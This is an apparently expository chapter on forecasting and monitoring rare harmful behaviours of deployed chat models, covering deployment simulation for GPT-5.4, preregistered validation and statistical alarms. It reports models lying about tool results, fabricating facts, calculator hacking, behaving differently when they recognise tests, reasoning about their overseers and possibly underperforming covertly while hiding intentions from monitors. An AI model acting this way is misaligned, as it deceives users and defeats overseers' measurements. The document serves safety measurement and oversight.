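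Estimating the hazard late in a run takes many long runs when the harm is rare. If the hazard near the end of a 100-hour run is 0.1% an hour, testers need about 1,000 such runs to see ten first failures in the last ten hours. A developer could finish them in a 14-day window with roughly 330 copies of the agent working in parallel. But no number of copies would let the developer observe the last 16 days of a 30-day run within that window, so a forecast for those days depends entirely on the assumed shape of the hazard.

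## Forecasts compared with observed rates in ChatGPT deployments

A developer can measure how much such changes matter in practice by forecasting the rates for a real release and then counting how often users encounter each behaviour. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. They made the forecasts with deployment simulation, the method whose baseline was the line through three earlier releases.

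### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would behave in its place. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
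3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody tracks yet.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

The forecast estimates the earlier sum $r = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$ using the new model's elicitation probabilities $p(x)$ and the old deployment's mix of inputs $D(x)$. Unlike the fitted line, it needs no calibration. Williams and colleagues write 5.4 → 5.2 when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment.

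The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. If GPT-5.4 led people to confide in it more, the resulting messages would not appear in GPT-5.2's conversations. Preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tool results, and stating in the reasoning that the conversation is a test. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading.

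The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover days 7 to 21 after its release. This leaves out the first week, when many people are probably trying out the new model. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but retrospectively. Three releases and 20 behaviours give 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates.

### How close the forecasts came to the observed rates

Across the 60 pairs, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

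The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the behaviours differ so much in how common they are. GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty about 110 times as often as it voiced awareness of a test, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. A developer could get them roughly right by assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. The published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a direct comparison:

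| Measure for GPT-5.4, 20 behaviours | Deployment simulation | GPT-5.2's observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of logarithms | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 | 13 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5 |

The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a search. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 35.2. Over 10 million turns, that means about 3,500 events instead of the forecast 170. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far one can rely on the current method.

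Other forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 207. A developer who assumed the rate would stay the same would not have predicted this threefold increase.

Williams and colleagues emphasise cases like this, where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. There were 13 such cases among the types of disallowed content that the difficult prompts also cover. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt and the test therefore gave no direction. Excluding these three cases narrows the gap to nine out of ten against seven out of ten. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right in 84% of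 cases with large changes.

The simulation was also closer than GPT-5.2's rate to the rate observed with GPT-5.4 for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed that much, but for only three of the other nine. Looking at the 11 favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly on behaviours selected because they changed. The developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and can only see where the simulation disagrees with the previous rate. According to the published figures, the two differed by at least a factor of 1.5 for eight behaviours, and each was closer for four.

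How useful simulation is also seems to depend on how much a release changes. For GPT-5.1, which differed a lot from GPT-5, the simulation came closer to the observed rate than the previous rate did for eight of the nine types of disallowed content with published figures, compared with three of the nine for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.4. Previous rates cannot predict a behaviour that has just appeared, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but an audit of simulated replies can detect it.

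Part of the forecast error comes from the simulation's own biases, which comparing two simulations can cancel. For harassment, simulating GPT-5.2 on its own users' prefixes gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 56.0. Simulating GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is about a third below the observed GPT-5.2 rate but almost the same as the simulated one. Scaling the observed rate by the simulated change (56.0 × 36.5/37.6) gives a forecast of 54, closer to the 63.4 observed for GPT-5.4. Climate scientists use the same idea in quantile delta mapping, where they carry over the simulated change rather than the simulated level. Williams and colleagues use such comparisons to forecast the direction of change, but not to forecast rates. Applying the correction to all nine types of disallowed content reduces the typical error for GPT-5.4 only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

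### The preregistered tests

Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues preregistered two hypotheses, that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous rates and that it would be more accurate than the line fitted to difficult prompts. They measured accuracy by the average likelihood penalty per behaviour.

The test used sign flips. If two methods are equally good, the difference between their penalties for each behaviour is equally likely to favour either method. With nine behaviours there are $2^9 = 512$ ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of these that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did.

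They revised the forecasts once and the analysis once. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

| Stage | Against previous rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | better for 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better for 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | better for 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better for 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | better for 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better for 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

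The April revision made the simulated environment more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind, but they were made after the release. The earlier forecasts, made before the release, did not convincingly beat either baseline.

After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes. The first, in the difficult-prompts line, had made that baseline too weak. The second was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which was 267.7 per 100,000 but had been entered as 74. GPT-5.4's observed rate was 322.3, so the error had made GPT-5.2's rate look like a poor forecast when it was a good one.

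The final comparison with the difficult prompts has a p-value of 0.047, or 24 of the 512 sign patterns. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call it confirmatory. A p-value has its usual meaning only if the analysis would have been the same whatever the outcomes were, and a team that has seen the outcomes can't guarantee that. It might look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a good one. Both corrections hurt the team's own method, which makes deliberate tuning unlikely, but a result that moves from 0.13 to 0.006 to 0.047 is fragile. The nine categories also overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than the test assumes. OpenAI later merged harassment and hate in its difficult prompts because of this overlap.

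The difficult-prompts baseline was also easy to beat. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage over it came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, where the baseline's estimates were far too low. Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged would have improved on the baseline by about 95% as much as the simulation did.

The simulation did not beat the previous rates overall (p = 0.66), but that result depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the likelihood penalty gives them most of the weight. The simulation's largest penalty came from fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 against an observed 322. Without that behaviour, the total would have favoured the simulation. Excluding it after seeing the results would be cherry-picking, but the test covered only 20 behaviours in one release, so it does not rule out an advantage for simulation.

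### What caused the errors

Users may send GPT-5.4 different messages from those they sent GPT-5.2, and the simulated environment may differ from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, with GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from its own deployment. Writing $r(5.4)$ for the observed rate, the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two factors:

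$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left-hand factor of the product measures the effect of changing only the prefixes, and the right-hand factor measures the effect of changing only the environment, using prefixes from the same deployment. Errors from these two sources can partly cancel, so a small total error can hide larger ones. For example, if the environment made a rate four times too low and the old prefixes made it two times too high, the forecast would be only two times too low.

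The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone therefore made the rate at least eight times too low, since $21/2.5 \approx 8$. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that their software for generating replies differed from what ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this.

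This is encouraging, because a developer has more control over its simulator than over its users. But the factor of 2.5 comes from a period of relatively little change. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive chat models released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. In the earlier example of agentic tasks growing from 1% to 20% of use, the old prefixes alone would make the forecast 20 times too low. A developer also can't run this decomposition before a release, because that requires conversations with the new model. It can only measure the environment's error for the previous model and hope that the error is similar for the new one.

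Chance adds to both factors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, includes a rough way to judge how much. If the simulation contains $k_{\text{sim}}$ events and the real traffic $k_{\text{prod}}$, the effective count is

$$k = \left(\frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}}+\frac{1}{k_{\text{prod}}}\right)^{-1}$$

and if the two true rates are equal, the observed ratio will lie within a factor of $e^{1.645/\sqrt{k}}$ about 90% of the time. In a simulation of about 200,000 replies, 1.7 calculator hacks per 100,000 amount to three or four events, against about 250 in the real traffic. Chance could then explain a factor of about 2.5, not 21. For harassment, with about 73 simulated events and 440 real ones, chance explains a factor of 1.2 and the actual error was 1.7. Both errors are therefore mostly bias, and simulating more conversations would not have removed them.

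### Rates that change from week to week

The prefixes for GPT-5.4's forecast came from conversations between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, and the outcomes came from 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long window to average out seasonal variation, but later suspected that more recent conversations would have been better.

For a typical behaviour, the weekly rate varied more within one model's deployment than between neighbouring deployments. For the behaviours that varied most, it varied more between deployments. GPT-5.4 was excluded from this analysis because its data covered too short a period.

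The comparison can't establish that users' behaviour matters more than the model does. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, so some of the variation within a deployment came from changes to the product. Some of it is probably sampling noise. If the weekly rates come from the samples of 200,000 conversations, there were about 27,000 conversations a week for GPT-5.2. A behaviour with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would then produce about three events a week on average, and a chance difference between one event in one week and five in another would look like a fivefold change in the rate.

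For forecasting, the fact that the rate changes matters more than the cause. A rate measured over two weeks of real traffic may be precise for those weeks and still poorly predict the rate over the next two months, even with the same model.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Volunteers had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. These are probably geometric averages, since the arithmetic average of GPT-5.4's 20 errors with private data is alone 2.6. The WildChat forecasts also correctly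 predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

An average error below 2.5 is surprisingly good for such old data, but part of this success, like part of the 0.91 correlation, comes from some behaviours always being common and others always rare. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined this more closely by ranking five OpenAI models on each of 19 behaviours, first by observed rate and then by rate on WildChat. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the public conversations carry some information about differences between models. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, although no earlier model in the data had behaved that way.

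In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is of little use for studying these behaviours because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

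Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model was unsure.

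Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had already ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Nobody compared these results with observed rates for models from developers other than OpenAI, so they don't show whether the forecasts would be as accurate for Claude as for ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, though a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

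### Tests that the model can recognise

A test also departs from deployment if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently for that reason. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests, misbehaves at rate $p_t$ when it does and at rate $p_d$ when it does not. The measured rate is

$$a\,p_t + (1-a)\,p_d$$

If $a$ is close to 1, the test measures almost only $p_t$. Williams and colleagues estimated how recognisable different kinds of test are by showing whole transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how somebody oversees or scores it.

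| Source of the transcripts | Labelled an evaluation when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional alignment tests | almost 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 62% to 76% |
| Traditional capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

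As an invented example, suppose GPT-5.2 misbehaved once per 100,000 turns when it recognised a test and 10 times per 100,000 otherwise. A traditional test with $a = 99\%$ would measure 1.1 per 100,000. The simulation would measure 9.5 per 100,000, the same as the rate in real use. A developer relying on traditional tests alone would expect 110 events in 10 million turns, but about 950 would occur.

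This example is a worst case because it assumes that the model always acts on what it could work out if asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test far less often than its copy could identify one. When GPT-5.2 did mention being in a test, or reasoned about oversight, this was more likely to affect its decisions in traditional tests than in the simulation. How much this changed the rates of misbehaviour is unknown.

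The similar percentages for real and simulated conversations don't prove that a model can't tell them apart. It might label 5% of each as evaluations and still notice a subtle difference when it sees them side by side. GPT-5.2 was also replying to prefixes from its own deployment. A new model would have another clue if it noticed a predecessor's style in the earlier replies presented as its own. Even so, simulated conversations are much closer to real use than exam questions are, which is probably the method's most valuable property for forecasting rates.

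### Two weeks, filtered traffic and OpenAI's graders

The 700,000 conversations give quite precise estimates of most of GPT-5.4's rates, but only for two weeks in March 2026. They can't show whether the rates rose in the following months as users found new wordings or gave the model longer tasks.

The forecasts and observed rates also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The study left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the model through the API (OpenAI's interface for other software), and its coding agent, Codex. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats. If half of all conversations fell outside the study and had five times the rate of harmful replies, the overall rate would be three times the one observed. Comparing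 the forecasts with the outcomes could not reveal this difference, because the same filters applied to both.

The forecasts and observed rates also share graders, so a good match shows that the simulation predicts what the graders will flag, and they sometimes flag the wrong things. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the next model's score on difficult prompts about hate fell because users had asked for translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations creates false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more for some models than others. For instance, a model could appear to have invented a name that was in the original conversation. These false alarms could matter a good deal because the result of the comparison with previous rates depended on fabricated facts.

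For misaligned behaviours, the graders rely on the model's reasoning to judge its intent. Williams and colleagues warn that later models' reasoning may be less legible, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions. This may already be happening. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was drastically harder to monitor and that OpenAI probably could not catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. If a model hides its intentions both in the simulation and after release, the forecast and the observed rate can agree while both are far too low.

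The audit found no new type of misbehaviour above its detection threshold in GPT-5.4's traffic. Some evidence on how well OpenAI's monitoring catches unfamiliar behaviour comes from its internal coding agents, where a monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real transcripts that people had labelled for severity, removed the description of each transcript's kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 transcripts at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they can miss serious misbehaviour of an unfamiliar kind even when the monitor flags it.

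Even so, the comparison is far better evidence than a score on hard prompts for the behaviours it covers, which occur at least a few times per 100,000 turns in ordinary chat. But Williams and colleagues say that a million simulated conversations would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but has not yet published the observed rates to compare them with. In April 2026 it reran GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.5 and estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Its estimates leave out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected lower rates in practice. It also warned of "sometimes significant biases".

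By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. The new harassment estimate, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in the new way, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the sixfold drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably comes from the change in how OpenAI measures the rate, not from a change in the models' behaviour.

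In July, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It based the forecast on a comparison of two simulations, which should cancel much of the bias. It used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so ten categories with no real changes would still produce one false alarm on average. The simulator seems to have improved, although the evidence for this is a check on the environment rather than a forecast that came true. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the median error was 1.2, and most of the remaining errors were small enough to be due to chance.

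A realistic test environment is much harder to build for coding agents. An agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time with these resources and 11.6% of the time without them. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in this simulation and in real use. Using the same kind of simulation, OpenAI forecast slightly more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 inside the company, nearly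 all of it minor, but published no later count to compare with the forecast.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar forecast from September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Observed rates have not yet appeared for this forecast either, and no other developer or outside evaluator seems to have published a comparison like the one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it will make validation a priority in future reports. To validate a forecast, it would have to keep the simulator and graders unchanged until the outcomes are known, even if it has built better ones by then.

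## Revising the estimate after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can count harmful events in real traffic instead of relying on a forecast made before release. But the developer still has to estimate the rate for the next few weeks from counts of the past few. The developer will also want to check the count often, and ordinary confidence intervals assume that the data are checked only once.

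### How much recent data to use

A longer window contains more events, but they are older on average. Williams and colleagues came to suspect that more recent conversations would have improved their forecasts, though the best window length depends on how rare the behaviour is.

Suppose that the logarithm of the rate rises by $g$ a day, that graders find $\lambda$ events a day, and that the developer uses the last $L$ days to estimate the rate $h$ days from now. The middle of the window lies $L/2$ days back, so by the forecast day the log rate will have risen by about $g(L/2+h)$, which is the bias. The window contains $\lambda L$ events on average, and the logarithm of a Poisson count has a variance of about one divided by its average. Adding the squared bias and the variance gives

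$$\text{squared error} \approx g^2\left(\frac{L}{2}+h\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda L}$$

The first term grows with $L$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$L^2\left(\frac{L}{2}+h\right) = \frac{1}{\lambda g^2}$$

If the rate doubles every 60 days, $g$ is $\ln 2/60$, or 0.0116. For a forecast 14 days ahead, the best windows are:

| Observed events | Best window | Events in the window | Typical error of the forecast |
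|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 18 days | 18 | factor of 1.4 |
| One in ten days | 45 days | 4.5 | factor of 1.9 |

The estimate for the rarer behaviour relies on older data and fewer events, so both parts of its error are larger. If the behaviour occurred once every 100 days, the best window would be about 106 days long and contain only one event, which is too few for the approximation to hold.

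The developer doesn't need to use exactly the best window. At one event a day, a window of 10 or 30 days gives an error of about 1.5, compared with 1.4 for the best window, but 90 days gives 2.0. Not knowing $g$ is a harder problem. The developer can't estimate it from a short record, so they have to assume a plausible speed of change, for instance from earlier models. If the rate doubles every 30 days, the best window for the more common behaviour falls to about 10 days.

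At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues average the daily estimates over seven days, and their system alerts a member of staff when the weekly figure shifts by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. With 10,000 to 100,000 labelled items a day, that smallest change is 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. For a simple comparison of two weeks with $N$ events each, it is roughly $2.8\sqrt{2/N}$, so detecting a 5% change takes about 6,300 events a week. With seven events a week, the rate would have to rise to about two and a half times its old level to be detected. Dobi and colleagues also found that for many types of content, daily fluctuations came less from sampling than from labelling decisions and changes in topic, and a larger sample would not remove the fluctuations from those two sources.

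### Checking the rate every day

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the developer calculates it once, at a time chosen in advance. A developer who recalculates it every day, and acts the first time it excludes the expected rate, has another chance of error each day. For a normally distributed average, the chance that the interval excludes the true value at least once is about 19% with ten equally spaced checks and about 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

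Dividing the 5% chance of error among the looks makes the intervals wider than necessary. Each day's interval uses nearly the same events as the previous day's, so their chances of error overlap heavily.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that is right at every look simultaneously:

$$P(r \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 0.95$$

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the rate is $r$, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true and the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The confidence sequence keeps every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. The developer can check the data at any time and use them to decide whether to stop or continue.

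While the record stays clean, the developer can update the estimate as often as they like without raising the chance of error. After $n$ clean interactions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is $3/n$. If the true rate is $r$, this bound can fall below it only if the first $3/r$ interactions are all clean, which has about a 5% chance.

If the rate drifts, the guarantee changes. Some constructions, including the betting one above, require a constant rate. Another, by Howard and colleagues, allows the rate to change at every step, but its intervals then cover the *running average* of the rate since monitoring began. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, restate it as

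$$|\mu_t - \hat\mu_t| < \frac{u(V_t)}{t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of the true rates up to time $t$, and $\hat\mu_t$ is the observed average. $V_t$ is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and a prediction made from earlier outcomes, and the function $u$ converts this sum into a margin of error. For a rare behaviour, the prediction is always close to zero and each event adds about 1, so $V_t$ is roughly the number of events.

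If the rate is constant for 90 days and then triples, the running average 30 days later is only 1.5 times the original rate. An interval for that average can be valid and still be a poor estimate of the rate that current users face.

### Alarms for a harmful shift

Inputs change all the time after a release, mostly without doing harm, so an alarm for every change would be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that responds only to a rise in the error rate itself:

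1. Calculate an upper bound $U$ on the rate from the test data.
2. Label outputs as they arrive and use a confidence sequence to update a lower bound $B_t$ on the average rate since release.
3. Raise the alarm when $B_t$ exceeds $U$ plus a tolerance that the developer has chosen.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

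For rare harms, $U$ is a serious weakness. After 10,000 tests with no harmful behaviour, a 95% upper bound is 30 per 100,000. If the true rate in testing was 1 per 100,000, it could rise almost thirtyfold without justifying an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that one can use an absolute threshold instead, such as the rate the developer forecast publicly.

The method also needs correct labels, and people can check only a small part of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a few human labels with many from a model. In the simplest version, the estimated rate is

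$$\text{grader's rate on unchecked outputs} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{grader's label)}$$

where the second average covers the outputs that people checked. The correction removes the grader's bias whatever its quality, but it can be noisy. If the grader and the human reviewers disagree on one reply in 1,000, then 10,000 human labels leave a standard error of about 32 per 100,000 from the correction alone. That would hide a rate of 10 per 100,000.

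Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small model answering exam-style questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. From step 200, they gave the model questions that were too hard for it, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method, which combined human labels with grader models, raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. With more accurate grader models, the alarm came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no human labels never raised the alarm. These errors were common, so the delay would be far longer for a rare behaviour.

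### How long a tripled rate goes unnoticed

An average since release responds slowly to a recent change because it includes all the earlier data. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test every day and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a probability $\delta$ of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ days.

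A *cumulative-sum* alarm applies this idea to a particular change. Suppose the developer knows the usual number of events per day, $\lambda$, and wants to detect a tripling. A day with $k$ events is $3^k e^{-2\lambda}$ times as probable at the tripled rate as at the usual one. The alarm adds the logarithm of this ratio to a score every day and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative:

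$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + k_t\ln 3 - 2\lambda\right)$$

Each event adds 1.1 to the score, and each day subtracts $2\lambda$. At the usual rate the score falls by $0.9\lambda$ a day on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After a tripling it rises by

$$3\lambda\ln 3 - 2\lambda \approx 1.3\lambda$$

A threshold of 6.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and allows on average at most one false alarm in 1,000 days. The score takes about $6.9/1.3\lambda$ days to reach it:

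| Usual rate of observed events | Approximate delay after the rate triples |
|---|---|
| One a day | 5 days |
| One in ten days | 53 days |
| One in 100 days | 530 days |

In each case, the developer sees about 16 events between the change and the alarm. If graders check only 1% of the traffic, about 1,600 harmful events occur among users in that time. Grading more traffic shortens the delay and is one of the few remedies within the developer's control.

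Larger changes are easier to detect. If the usual rate is one event a day, the same alarm takes less than a day to detect a tenfold increase but about 35 days to detect a doubling. If the rate rises by only half, the score still tends to fall, so the alarm goes off only by chance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that larger increases in harm also shorten the expected delay for a method that doesn't require the developer to specify the new rate.

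The developer's baseline rate also has to be accurate. If it is half the true rate, the alarm will go off after about 35 days even though nothing has changed. A baseline estimated from four or five events could easily be that far off.

### Belief combined with a clean record

When a harm is so rare that it has not yet occurred, the developer has only a growing clean record and its prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini's approach required a complete description of those beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini and colleagues developed later, requires only a partial one. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the rate meets a certain goal. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion from all the belief distributions that fit this statement.

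Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and suppose the developer wants to show that it is at most $p$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the favourable belief sits exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest sits just above $p$, where a clean record is as easy as possible to obtain without the claim being true. After $n$ clean interactions, the confidence in the claim is at least

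$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For example, a developer might be 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000 and want 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 100,000. Reaching that confidence takes about 83,000 clean interactions, compared with 300,000 without the prior belief.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's self-driving car example. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, are enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With only 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million. No distance could support a claim that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because the prior belief gives no reason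 to expect that.

The worst case depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic belief for a bound on the rate is not the most pessimistic for other quantities, and that using that belief for those quantities gives results that are too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) separately derive the worst case for the probability of future operation without failure.

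Poor records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log doesn't distinguish the two failures, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. An AI developer would have a similar problem if its log didn't separate harmful replies from needless refusals.

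### New cities and new versions

A clean record belongs to the system and conditions that produced it. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of it carries over when a car moves to a new city or receives new software. The assessor now adds a confidence $\phi$ that the failure rate after the change is no higher than before. Suppose the car had already driven the 69 million miles needed for the claim:

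| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has even 1% doubt about the comparison, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving. At 80% doubt, it needs more driving than the old version did from the start. This is because the strong prior belief that the engineering goal had been met applied only to the old version, and it carries over to the new one only to the extent that the assessor trusts the comparison.

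A very long clean record can increase the amount of new driving required. It makes the old version look almost perfect, and in the worst case the new version is worse exactly when the old one is almost perfect.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, examined a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. They assumed 80% prior confidence in a good failure rate in each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Under these assumptions, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

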